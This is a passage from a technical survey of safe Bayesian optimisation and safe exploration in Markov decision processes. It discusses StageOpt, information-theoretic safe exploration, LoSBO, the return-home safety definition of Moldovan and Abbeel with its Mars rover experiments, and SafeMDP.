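When performance and safety are separate functions, they may have different units and vary by different amounts, as with a robot's gripping force and its temperature. Extensions of SafeOpt to this case choose the input with the widest interval across all the functions. If the safety function varies a tenth as much as the performance function, its intervals are about a tenth as wide, so the learner mostly measures possible maximisers rather than expanders.

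*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the comparison by splitting the task into two stages. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first measures only at expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one, until the certified set stops growing or a time limit runs out. It then runs an ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB inside that set. In a clinical trial, researchers could ask patients only about comfort in the first stage, without also measuring the treatment's benefit.

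The guarantee also has two parts. One theorem bounds how many measurements it takes to expand the set, using a formula much like SafeOpt's. The other bounds how many it takes to get within a chosen distance of the best performance in the expanded set.

In simulations on a grid of 25 by 25 points, StageOpt enlarged the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner. The safety functions varied a tenth as much as the performance function, which suits StageOpt. A learner that stops early would do worse with StageOpt, because it may have used all its measurements to enlarge the set.

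Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns on a 32-channel spinal electrode for one tetraplegic patient, whose task was gripping. They ran 564 trials over ten weeks. The physicians were confident that StageOpt had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. It tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns were better than the physicians' best choice.

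This is impressive for a method tested on a real patient, but the study had only one patient and no comparison group. The model also assumed that the patient's response to stimulation did not change over time, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge. If ten weeks of practice improved the patient's grip, the later patterns would look better than the physicians' earlier choice for that reason alone.

### Choosing measurements by what they reveal about safety

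SafeOpt and StageOpt use L to decide which inputs are expanders. If L is too high, few inputs qualify. If it is too low, nearly all of them do, and the learner wastes measurements far from the edge of the safe set. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues remove L from this decision. They also certify an input as safe without L, using only that input's own confidence interval.

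The ISE method treats the safety of each input z as a yes-or-no question. The entropy of the answer is highest when the model assigns equal probability to safe and unsafe, and close to zero when either probability is near 1. For every certified x and every z in the domain, the learner calculates how much a measurement at x would reduce the entropy at z, averaged over the possible readings. It then measures at the x from the pair with the largest reduction.

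The exact average has no closed formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy at z with

log 2 · exp(−(μ/σ)² / (π log 2))

where μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation at z and the threshold is zero. The approximation is close: for a mean two standard deviations above the threshold, it gives 0.110, and the exact entropy is 0.109.

The learner usually measures near the edge of the certified set, because it learns most about the inputs outside from readings there. It measures in the interior when that is more informative, for example because the readings there are less noisy. SafeOpt and StageOpt ignore differences in noise when they choose where to measure.

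Bottero and colleagues ran ISE on 100 random functions of two inputs. It enlarged the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with any value of L they tried, and about as fast as an older heuristic that also finds expanders without L. They also tested the function e^(−x) + 0.05, which rises steeply on one side and flattens out just above the threshold on the other. On this function, StageOpt explored poorly both when L was too high and when it was too low.

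ISE also avoids the grid that SafeOpt needs. A grid with 50 points per dimension has 2,500 points in two dimensions and 6.25 million in four. Bottero and colleagues ran ISE directly in five dimensions. In nine and ten dimensions, they restricted each choice to a random line through the domain. The calculation is still demanding because the learner searches over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions.

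Bottero and colleagues' convergence theorem is weaker than SafeOpt's. It shows that if the safe set stops growing and the predicted mean stays bounded, the learner's uncertainty inside the set eventually falls below any chosen level. It does not show that the set reaches any particular size, and they leave a result like SafeOpt's to future work. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) extends the approach from exploration to optimisation, where the goal is again only the best input reachable from the seed through safe evaluations.

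A method that doesn't use L still depends on other constants, such as the width of the confidence bounds. Bottero and colleagues set these bounds at the usual two standard deviations from the mean in all their experiments, and they describe the resulting safety as holding for each measurement, not for the whole run.

### What happens when the constants are guesses

In the eight-input example, L = 2 is too high: the seed cannot certify even its neighbour, so the safe set never grows. L = 0.5 is too low, and input 1 wrongly certifies the unsafe input 5 in the second round, even if every measurement is perfect.

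Experiments by Fiedler and colleagues show how often guesses at the other constants go wrong. They generated 100 random functions whose norm was exactly 10 and gave the model the correct kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the model's prediction everywhere. On average, it didn't for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions.

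An interval can fail in a place that never matters for safety, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They compared the two-standard-deviation heuristic with the tighter valid formula, in which the number of standard deviations on each side is

N + √(log det(I + K/v) − 2 log δ)

when the noise variance v in the model is correct. Here N is a bound on the norm of f, K is the same kernel matrix as before, and det is the determinant. For a noise variance of 0.01, δ = 0.1 and N = 2, this gives about 5 standard deviations after one reading, far fewer than the 130 of the older formula. But if N is too low by some amount, the interval is too narrow by that many standard deviations on each side.

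The table shows their results for SafeOpt and for LoSBO, their own algorithm, which bases safety only on L and a bound on the noise. They ran each method 10,000 times on each function, for 20 rounds per run. The last column shows how far the function's value at the recommended input had risen from the threshold towards the true maximum.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
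|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, N = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, N = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, N = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, which matters because an engineer has only one machine. The guesses look tolerable on average, with fewer than 1% of runs unsafe for N = 2.5, within the δ of 0.01 that Fiedler and colleagues had asked for. But on the worst function, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe with N = 2.5, and 2,862 with the heuristic.

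Setting the bound on the norm too high is safe but quickly becomes useless. About two thirds of the runs never started when the bound was twice the true norm, and almost a third never started even when the bound was correct.

Using the correct norm does not help if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, roughly a tenth of the runs were unsafe. They report 12.57% across all functions and 9.43% for the worst one, which cannot both be right. According to Stenger and colleagues, practitioners most commonly make the cautious choice of short length scales and a kernel that allows fairly rough functions.

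### Safety from the Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO certifies an input x from a single reading y at x′ when

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible noise. The proof takes one line: f(x′) is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x. If L and E are correct, every input the learner tries is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. An engineer can even adjust the width of the Gaussian process intervals during the run, since safety does not depend on them.

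Once safety is separated from the model, SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually explores the certifiable set no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could get stuck on some unusual functions, although they never saw this happen.

The zeros for LoSBO in the table show that it is safe when L is correct, which the proof had already established. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from each test function and added 10%, which engineers can't do with an unknown function. They argue that engineers can bound L more reliably than the norm. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that estimating L is about as hard. That may well be true where the machine is a black box, though less so where a physical model or simulation exists.

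### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during the run, as *PACSBO* (2024) had done. In each round, they generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far, up to the noise, and calculate the norm of each. They then choose a bound near the top of the range of these norms. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound gets tighter.

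In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the method underestimated the norm only twice. On a function whose norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices with a guessed norm of 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with a guess of 25. The method stayed safe and found the optimum. On a real pendulum, it improved the controller over 30 trials without a failure.

The safety theorem is weaker than these results. With the settings in the experiments, it guarantees a safe run with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, and this guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence. The theorem also assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior assumption about f, so their method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution.

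A safe learner also takes readings only in the safe region, so its data are least informative about f outside that region, where it most needs them and where f may be much rougher. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. The state settles down if a = 0.9999 and grows without limit if a = 1.0001, so the score can collapse just beyond the edge of the safe region. They use this to argue for estimating the norm separately in small neighbourhoods, since a rough region elsewhere should not make the learner cautious everywhere. But the example also shows how smooth readings in the safe region could mislead a learner about f beyond it. Fiedler and colleagues raise a similar objection to estimating L from data, because the learner needs L before it can safely collect the data.

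Knowing the norm of f can at least make L unnecessary. When the kernel k has the same value k(x, x) at every input, f can change between two inputs x and x′ by at most its norm times √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))). For a norm of 2, a prior variance of 1 and a kernel value of 0.9, the change is at most about 0.89. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use this bound in place of L·d(x, x′). They also extend the safety guarantee to noise that depends on the input or occasionally takes extreme values, if the learner can sample from the noise distribution, but they still assume that the norm is known.

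A learner does not need assumptions about the safety function if it is allowed some unsafe trials. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes a method that keeps the rate of unsafe trials below a level chosen in advance, for any safety function. The level can be low but not zero, so the method suits only problems where some failures are tolerable.

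## Safe exploration as the ability to return

SafeOpt can measure at any certified input in any round, because a safe measurement never takes away a later choice. An agent in an MDP can lose later choices with a single move, even one that does no damage. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of skiers, who avoid valleys with no lift back up. It defines exploration as safe if the agent can probably still get home when somebody recalls it, a definition that uses no safety function or threshold.

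### What ordinary exploration guarantees assume

An ordinary exploring agent favours whatever it has rarely tried. R-MAX, a widely used algorithm of this kind, adds a bonus as large as the highest possible reward to every transition the agent doesn't yet know well. The agent then either collects the reward or learns that it isn't there. Most proofs that such algorithms learn efficiently assume that the MDP is ergodic, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this informally as the assumption that any mistake can eventually be forgiven. A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again by itself, so its MDP is not ergodic.

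Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, show where the assumption enters. They define the diameter D of an MDP as the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs between two states, for the pair of states where this number is largest. A learner that tries a poor action may land in a bad part of the MDP and need up to D steps to get out. Their algorithm, UCRL2, has a regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) of at most

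34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, for S states, A actions and T steps. A single irreversible move makes D infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

This is a practical problem as well as a gap in a proof. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that algorithms like UCRL2 assign high expected rewards to states they have never visited, and keep trying to reach them even when no route exists. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture, but a player who starts with a full wall can never produce it. Their own algorithm handles unreachable states by giving up on a transition after many failed attempts. However, it has to start in a set of states among which the agent can move freely, so it does not handle states the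 agent cannot leave.

Traps are harder, because the agent may learn about one only by falling into it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result, assuming that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. An agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. With probability 1, any given event, such as the agent's own destruction, then either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to it. Such an agent can still count as optimal after falling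 into a trap, because the definition compares it with the best policy from its present position.

Both groups respond by letting the agent ask a mentor for help. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent has no mentor and relies on what it already believes about its surroundings.

### Home with probability p

The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It must link different states, so that what the agent observes in one changes what it expects in others. Otherwise, the agent could learn about a cliff only by going over it. The kernel of a Gaussian process similarly links different inputs, which lets a learner certify inputs as safe before trying them.

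The operator chooses a home state and a safety level p. The agent follows an exploration policy until a random recall time and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent reaches home after the recall) ≥ p

This probability covers the agent's uncertainty about the MDP, the randomness of its moves and the timing of the recall. For the helicopter, it is the probability of landing safely when the operator ends the experiment, perhaps because fuel is low. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require certainty, because some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the machine.

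"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" assumes that a recall has the same probability, 1 − γ, at every step. In the paper's Mars experiment γ is 0.999, so the agent can expect about 1,000 steps before a recall. Because safety is averaged over recall times, a policy that is safe for 3,911 steps and then enters a trap by design still counts as safe at p = 0.98, since the recall comes before the trap with that probability.

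In practice the agent replans after every step, which keeps postponing such a trap. But each time it also takes the current state as home and applies the level p afresh, so small risks can add up, as they do under any per-step guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a remedy. The agent may follow its learned policy only while a backup policy could still return it to a safe set with probability at least 1 − ε. Each step has its own ε, and these values add up to the total permitted risk. The backup policy must be known to keep the system inside the safe set once it is there.

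The definition covers harm only if the harm prevents a return, so a rover that crushes a scientific instrument and then drives home counts as having explored safely. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can add other requirements, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, or a return within a fixed number of steps. Their earlier workshop paper with the same title treated such requirements as alternatives for different machines. A set of safe states suits a helicopter, because an experienced pilot can specify the speeds and angles from which it would land safely after a shutdown, while a robot crawling through earthquake rubble needs the ability to return.

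### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety in a Markov decision process is a property of policies, not of states or actions, so a list of safe states, or of safe actions in each state, is not enough to define it. A list works for inputs to a function, because a safe input stays safe however often the learner tries it. But suppose a rover has a 5% chance of getting stuck for good each time it crosses a patch of sand, and p is 0.8. It can cross four times, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81, but not five times, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. No fixed label for the sand would allow four crossings and forbid the fifth. In Moldovan and Abbeel's own example, one policy is safe at level 0.8 and another certainly ends in a trap, although both use the same action in the starting state and pass through the same later state.

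The conclusion depends on tolerating some risk. If p is 1 and the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can avoid every move that might take it somewhere without a certain way home, and a list works again. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) builds such a list for a robot whose moves have random outcomes with known probabilities. A state joins the list only if the robot has a guaranteed way to reach it and a guaranteed way back to its initial safe set, both without breaking the safety limit. The returnability rule of Turchetta and colleagues also works on sets of states, because each of their rover's moves has only one possible outcome.

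Moldovan and Abbeel's definition requires a single return policy that works with probability p across all the MDPs the agent considers possible. Requiring only that a way home exists would be too weak. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the agent considers each exit equally likely to be the one that leads home. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it.

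An engineer faces a similar problem when exactly one of two engine settings is safe and nobody knows which, but the engineer can refuse both and stay with a setting known to be safe. An agent in the valley has to choose an exit or stay there, so it needs to find out which exit is safe before it goes down.

Planning with the average of all the possible MDPs also fails. Suppose the way home leads through a gate that either opens at every attempt or never opens, and the agent believes with probability 0.95 that it works. In the average MDP, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 regardless of earlier failures, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, if the first attempt fails, every later one will too, so the probability of getting home is only 0.95. If the required probability of return is p = 0.98, planning with the average MDP would allow a trip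 that the definition forbids.

A function learner makes a related mistake if it relies on the predicted value of g and ignores the uncertainty around it. In an MDP the mistake can grow with every step, because the average model treats a fixed unknown as if it were redrawn at random each time.

### Why exact safety is hard to compute

In safe learning of an unknown function, checking whether an input is safe takes one calculation from its confidence interval. For Markov decision processes, Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether their safety condition holds is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

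The proof starts from one of these problems, 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "U or V or not W", each with three terms, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a map. The clauses lie one after another between a state S and the home state D, and the agent must pass through one term of each clause to get home from S. It can leave a term only if that term is true. The agent does not know which variables are true and considers every combination equally likely.

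Under the policy of going from D to S and waiting there, the agent has to cross all the clauses when the recall comes. A route that uses U in one clause and "not U" in another always fails, because one of the two is false. So a route with some chance of success exists exactly when the formula has a solution, and anyone who could decide whether the policy has any chance of being safe could solve 3SAT.

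Strictly, this shows that checking a given policy is hard. An agent that stayed at D would be safe without solving anything. The probabilities involved can also be tiny. With 20 variables, the best route may succeed about once in a million cases. The proof therefore rules out a fast exact method, but not good approximations at useful levels such as 0.98.

The problem is hard because the transition probabilities are unknown. In the workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel note that if the agent knows them, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

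### A lower bound the agent can compute

Their algorithm does plan with the average MDP, but it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Let P(s′) be the unknown probability that a given action leads to state s′, and P̄(s′) its average under the belief. The penalty for the action is

σ = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − P̄(s′))]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and E is the average under the belief. The penalty is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly, and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the total reward in the average MDP, with these penalties included, is never higher than the true expected total, as long as the true total always lies between 0 and 1. A probability of returning home always does.

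For the gate, σ is −2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or −0.095. If v is the value of trying until the gate opens, then

v = −0.095 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × v

which gives v = 0.9. The true probability of getting home is 0.95, and the average model without the penalty gives 1. The corrected value errs on the safe side, but it doubles the risk of failure from 5% to 10%. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments.

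Each round of the algorithm then has four steps:

1. The agent updates its belief with what it has just observed and computes the penalties.
2. It finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP in which reaching home pays 1 and ends the run, and every other move costs its penalty. The solution gives a lower bound v(s) on the probability of getting home from each state s.
3. It finds the exploration policy with the highest expected reward, including exploration bonuses, among those whose safety bound is at least p. The bound is the expected sum over all steps t of γᵗ·((1 − γ)·v + γ·σ), where v and σ belong to the state and action at step t.
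4. It takes one action and starts again, until there is nothing left to explore.

Step 2 can come before step 3 because the return policy matters only for safety, so the agent can simply choose the best one. In the sum, γᵗ is the probability that the agent is still exploring at step t, and 1 − γ is the probability that the recall comes then. (The best exploration policy often picks among several actions at random, which led to aimless wandering in the experiments, so the agent takes the safest of the actions that the policy proposes.)

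The algorithm works with any exploration method that uses bonuses, including R-MAX. It may reject safe policies, partly because of the doubled risk and partly because the return policy is a fixed rule that does not adapt to what the agent might learn while returning. Moldovan and Abbeel accept this loss because existing exploration methods do not find the best policy either.

### Grid worlds

The first experiments in "Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" used small grid maps whose squares had random heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop from any height but climb only one level at a time, so it could not return from a drop of two or more levels unless a more gradual route led back up. On each square, it saw the heights of the surrounding squares. The exploration bonus for a move was proportional to the number of unknown squares it would reveal.

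An R-MAX explorer with this bonus got stuck before it had observed the whole map. The safe explorer did not make one of the moves at first because it had not found a way back. It made the move after observing more of the map and finding a return route.

On another map, moving east would prevent the explorer from returning only if an unseen square had one particular height out of five, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. An explorer with a lower p moved east, where the bonuses were much larger, but an explorer with p = 1 did not. With the risk doubled, the algorithm would treat this move as safe with a probability of only about 0.6, so it would refuse the move at p = 0.7 even though the definition allows it.

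Moldovan and Abbeel also generated maps at random, from 1,000 maps of 10 by 10 squares to 20 maps of 40 by 40, and made some squares inaccessible. The safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered.

### Martian terrain

The larger test simulated a rover on a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 squares with 20-metre sides. The rover was based on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can stand on slopes of up to 45° but can climb only 5° without slipping. The simulated rover could move down slopes of up to 45° and up slopes of up to 5°, so any descent steeper than 5° was one-way unless it could find a gentler route back.

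The rover started with a rough height map from satellite data and could measure heights from a distance, less accurately the further away they were. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each 15,000-step run by how much the entropy of the height map fell, so a larger reduction means the rover learned more.

| Explorer | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, p = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
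| Safe, p = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| Safe, p = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even the most cautious explorer learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one. The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater, where it had little left to discover in its remaining steps. The safety constraint ruled out some attractive moves early on but kept the rest of the map accessible.

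Moldovan and Abbeel attribute the poor performance of plain exploration in the random grid worlds to the loss of ergodicity, since the usual efficiency guarantees no longer apply. On the Mars map, the crater is the more direct explanation. Such guarantees can be very loose at this scale. With 5,000 states, the UCRL2 bound is far above the most an agent could lose in 15,000 steps, even on a map without traps.

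Among the constrained explorers, those that accepted more risk learned more. At p = 0, which means no constraint, the benefit was gone. The rover must start to get stuck too often at some value of p below 0.7, but the experiment does not show where. Moldovan and Abbeel report one number for each level of p on one map, and it measures what the rover learned, not whether it could still get home. The random grid worlds are better evidence that a constraint can help exploration in general.

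SafeOpt's synthetic test had the opposite result: the unconstrained learner found better inputs. It could still try every other input after a bad reading, whereas a bad move in the Mars simulation ended the exploration. Some of this difference comes from how the tests were simulated, since a burst fuel line on a real engine would also end the run.

The Mars test also confirmed the argument against the average model. A constraint of 0.98 computed from that model, without the penalty, did as badly as no constraint.

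The main drawback is the amount of computation. Planning 15,000 steps takes about a day at 5.9 seconds per step. Moldovan and Abbeel consider the method almost as efficient as planning in a known MDP, but the agent has to replan after every step. Turchetta and colleagues object that solving a large linear program at each step is demanding even for small state spaces. Their own algorithm avoids this by assuming a known transition rule.

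### Two meanings of "ergodic"

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by choosing a suitable policy. Jaksch and colleagues call such an MDP "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for a stronger property, that every policy eventually visits every state. An ordinary road network is communicating, but it is not ergodic in this stronger sense, because a driver can choose to circle the same block forever.

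In statistics, the word "ergodic" describes averages. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a sequence of rewards ergodic if one agent's average reward over an infinitely long run equals the average reward of infinitely many agents at a single step. Their example is a game in which a player stakes everything on each coin toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth over all players grows by 5% per toss. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss and ends up with almost nothing.

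A player in this game can win back any loss with enough heads, so no single toss is irreversible. The rewards can also fail to be ergodic in an MDP where the agent can go anywhere. Suppose an agent can walk freely between two rooms, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step and the other 0, but its policy is to stay where it starts. If half of all agents start in each room, the average reward across agents is 0.5 per step, while each agent's own average over time is either 1 or 0. Safe exploration in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense depends on which moves are possible, while statistical ergodicity depends on the rewards under a particular policy.

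Baumann and colleagues connect the two through fatal states, which an agent can enter but never leave. They describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance per trip that somebody destroys the robot, and a safe route takes 20 steps. The robot earns about 89 points per trip on average on the direct route and 80 on the safe route, but it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 trips on the direct route.

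The two meanings of ergodicity differ even in this example. Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker, asymptotic form that compares the averages only in the long run. By that definition the rewards on the direct route are ergodic, because every robot is eventually destroyed and both averages are then zero. Statistical ergodicity therefore cannot be used to test for safety. Moldovan's doctoral thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, treats the two problems in separate chapters, one on planning when performance depends on a single run and the other on safe exploration.

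Kim and colleagues use "ergodicity" to mean reachability and returnability combined. Their definition is narrower than Moldovan and Abbeel's because the routes have to stay within safe states. An agent that knows every route on its map can still fail to meet this condition if it does not know which states along the way are safe.

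## Exploring states when the safety function is unknown

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, is designed for an agent that knows exactly which state each action leads to. Only the safety function f is unknown. As in SafeOpt, the agent learns about f from noisy measurements, using a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant L.

The agent can measure safety only at its current state, and it must travel through safe states to get there. SafeMDP therefore adds two tests to SafeOpt's certification rule.

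### Certified, reachable and returnable

Let S be the set of states that the agent may visit so far. At the start, S is the seed set. SafeMDP adds a state s to S only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent can certify s. This means that f(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ in S, where ε is the remaining error in f(s′).
2. The agent can reach s in one step from some state in S.
3. The agent can return from s to S, in any number of steps, passing only through states that meet the first condition.

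A state that meets all three conditions is visitable. The agent adds the visitable states to S and repeats the tests until a round adds no new states.

The agent needs only one step outward per round because the tests are repeated, and over many rounds it can get a long way from the seed. It can't postpone the return test, because an agent that has taken one step into a trap is already stuck.

To find the returnable states, the agent works backwards from S. It adds every certified state that has a move into S, then every certified state that has a move into the enlarged set, and so on. This is an ordinary graph search and doesn't require solving a linear program.

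The search is this simple because SafeMDP certifies states as safe before it looks for routes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified state is safe, so every route through certified states is safe too. The agent therefore doesn't have to evaluate each route under every possible f. If a valley has two exits and one is deadly, the agent can certify at most the harmless one, and it stays out of the valley until it has done so.

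### A ledge and a wall

The eight inputs from the SafeOpt example can also serve as eight states in a row, where the agent can move one step left or right. As before, L = 1, h = 0, the readings have no noise, and the agent starts at state 0.

On an open line, the agent ends up with the same set as SafeOpt, {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, but takes one round longer. SafeOpt certifies inputs 2 and 3 in round 2 and can measure at either immediately. The agent also certifies states 2 and 3 in round 2, but it can't visit state 3 until round 3 because that state is two steps from state 1. State 4 follows in round 4.

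Now suppose there is a ledge between states 2 and 3, which the agent can climb down but not up. In round 3 it stands at state 2, where f is 2, and certifies states 3 and 4. It could step down to state 3, but from there it could only continue to state 4 and then to state 5, which is unsafe. Neither state 3 nor state 4 is returnable, so the agent may visit only {0, 1, 2}.

If there is a wall between states 1 and 2 instead, the agent may visit only {0, 1}.

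| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of f | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open line | visitable | visitable | visitable | visitable | visitable | – | – | – |
| Ledge between 2 and 3 | visitable | visitable | visitable | certified only | certified only | – | – | – |
| Wall between 1 and 2 | visitable | visitable | certified only | certified only | – | – | – | – |

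The function is the same in all three cases. With the ledge, the certificates are also the same, and the agent loses access to two states only because it could not get back from them.

The wall also prevents the agent from certifying state 4. From state 1, where f is 2, the agent can still certify states 2 and 3 on the far side, because d(s, s′) measures the distance between two states regardless of the route the agent must take. But only a measurement at state 2 can certify state 4, and the agent can't get to state 2. A function learner can measure at any input as soon as it has certified it, so it never loses information in this way.

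A return route may pass through states the agent has not visited, so whether it may enter one state can depend on whether it has certified another. Suppose a lift runs from state 4, below the ledge, up to state 0. The agent can then step down to state 3, because it has certified state 4 and knows the lift leads home from there. If f at state 2 were 1.9 instead of 2, the agent could still certify state 3 but not state 4, and it would have to stay out of both.

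SafeMDP also requires a route within the seed set from every seed to every other. An agent at state 0 cannot use the knowledge that state 7 is safe, because state 5 lies in between. SafeOpt, however, can start with seeds from separate regions. With seeds 0 and 7, it would certify inputs 0 to 4 as before and also input 6, and it could switch freely between the two groups.

### The algorithm step by step

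In practice the agent works with confidence intervals, as in SafeOpt. Each round of SafeMDP has six steps:

1. The agent certifies new states by SafeOpt's rule, starting only from visitable states.
2. From the certified states, it keeps those that it can reach in one step from the previous visitable set and from which it can return to that set through certified states. These form the new visitable set.
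3. It finds the expanders, the visitable states where a high reading could certify a new state.
4. It picks the expander with the widest interval as its target.
5. It travels to the target by the shortest route through certified states, which it finds with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes.
6. It takes a reading there and updates the Gaussian process.

The agent stops when there are no expanders left or when none of them has an interval wider than ε. SafeOpt's other group of candidates, the possible maximisers, is missing because SafeMDP only maps the safe states and doesn't look for the best one. (Later methods add a reward to collect.)

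A route to the target always exists. The agent can get from the seed set to every visitable state, and back again, by following the steps from each round in turn. It can therefore travel between any two visitable states through the seed set, though Dijkstra's algorithm usually finds a shorter route.

The route may have to leave the visitable set, though. In the example with the lift, state 3 becomes visitable one round before state 4, but the only way home from state 3 is through state 4. Turchetta and colleagues say the search for a route stays within the visitable set, but their pseudocode and proof use the larger certified set, and the lift example shows that the larger set is necessary. The agent is just as safe there, since every state on the route is certified. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep their agent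 within the visitable set, which works on their grids because the agent can reverse every step.

A state certified as safe must also stay certified, so SafeMDP, like SafeOpt, intersects each new confidence interval with the previous ones. Withdrawing a certificate would leave SafeOpt with one fewer input to choose from, but an agent in an MDP might need that state to return to other safe states.

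### Which states are worth measuring

SafeMDP uses SafeOpt's definition of an expander, which doesn't account for movement. With the wall in place, state 1 counts as an expander if its upper end is at least 3, because a value that high would certify state 4 as safe. The agent may then measure state 1 repeatedly to learn about a state it can never visit.

Murali and colleagues use a different test in their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP. They also compute an optimistic set, which contains the states that would be visitable if f were at the upper end of its interval in every state. A visitable state is an expander if one move from it leads to a state that is in the optimistic set but not yet visitable. State 1 fails this test because its only move leads back to state 0. In the example with the lift, state 2 passes while the agent is still unsure about state 4, because state 3 would become visitable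 if state 4 were safe. If no state passes, the agent takes a reading at the visitable state it knows least about.

SafeMDP also tries to certify every state it can as safe, including states that nobody wants to visit. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) describes a module called GoOSE, which learns only about the safety of decisions that another algorithm has suggested. In experiments with SafeMDP as the benchmark, GoOSE needed less data than earlier methods for safe exploration.

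### The theorem counts measurements, not moves

The safety and exploration theorem for SafeMDP has the same assumptions as SafeOpt's, plus the condition that routes connect all the seeds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the agent's path is then safe, including those it only passes through. Within t* measurements, the visitable set also contains every state that would be visitable with error ε, and no state that would not be visitable with perfect knowledge of f. The number t* is the smallest t for which

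t / (βγ) ≥ C n / ε²

with β, γ and C as in SafeOpt's theorem. Here n is the number of states that would be visitable with perfect knowledge. On the open line n is 5, with the ledge it is 3, and with the wall it is 2. An obstacle therefore lowers the bound, because the agent has less to explore. The proof follows SafeOpt's, and the bound is just as loose.

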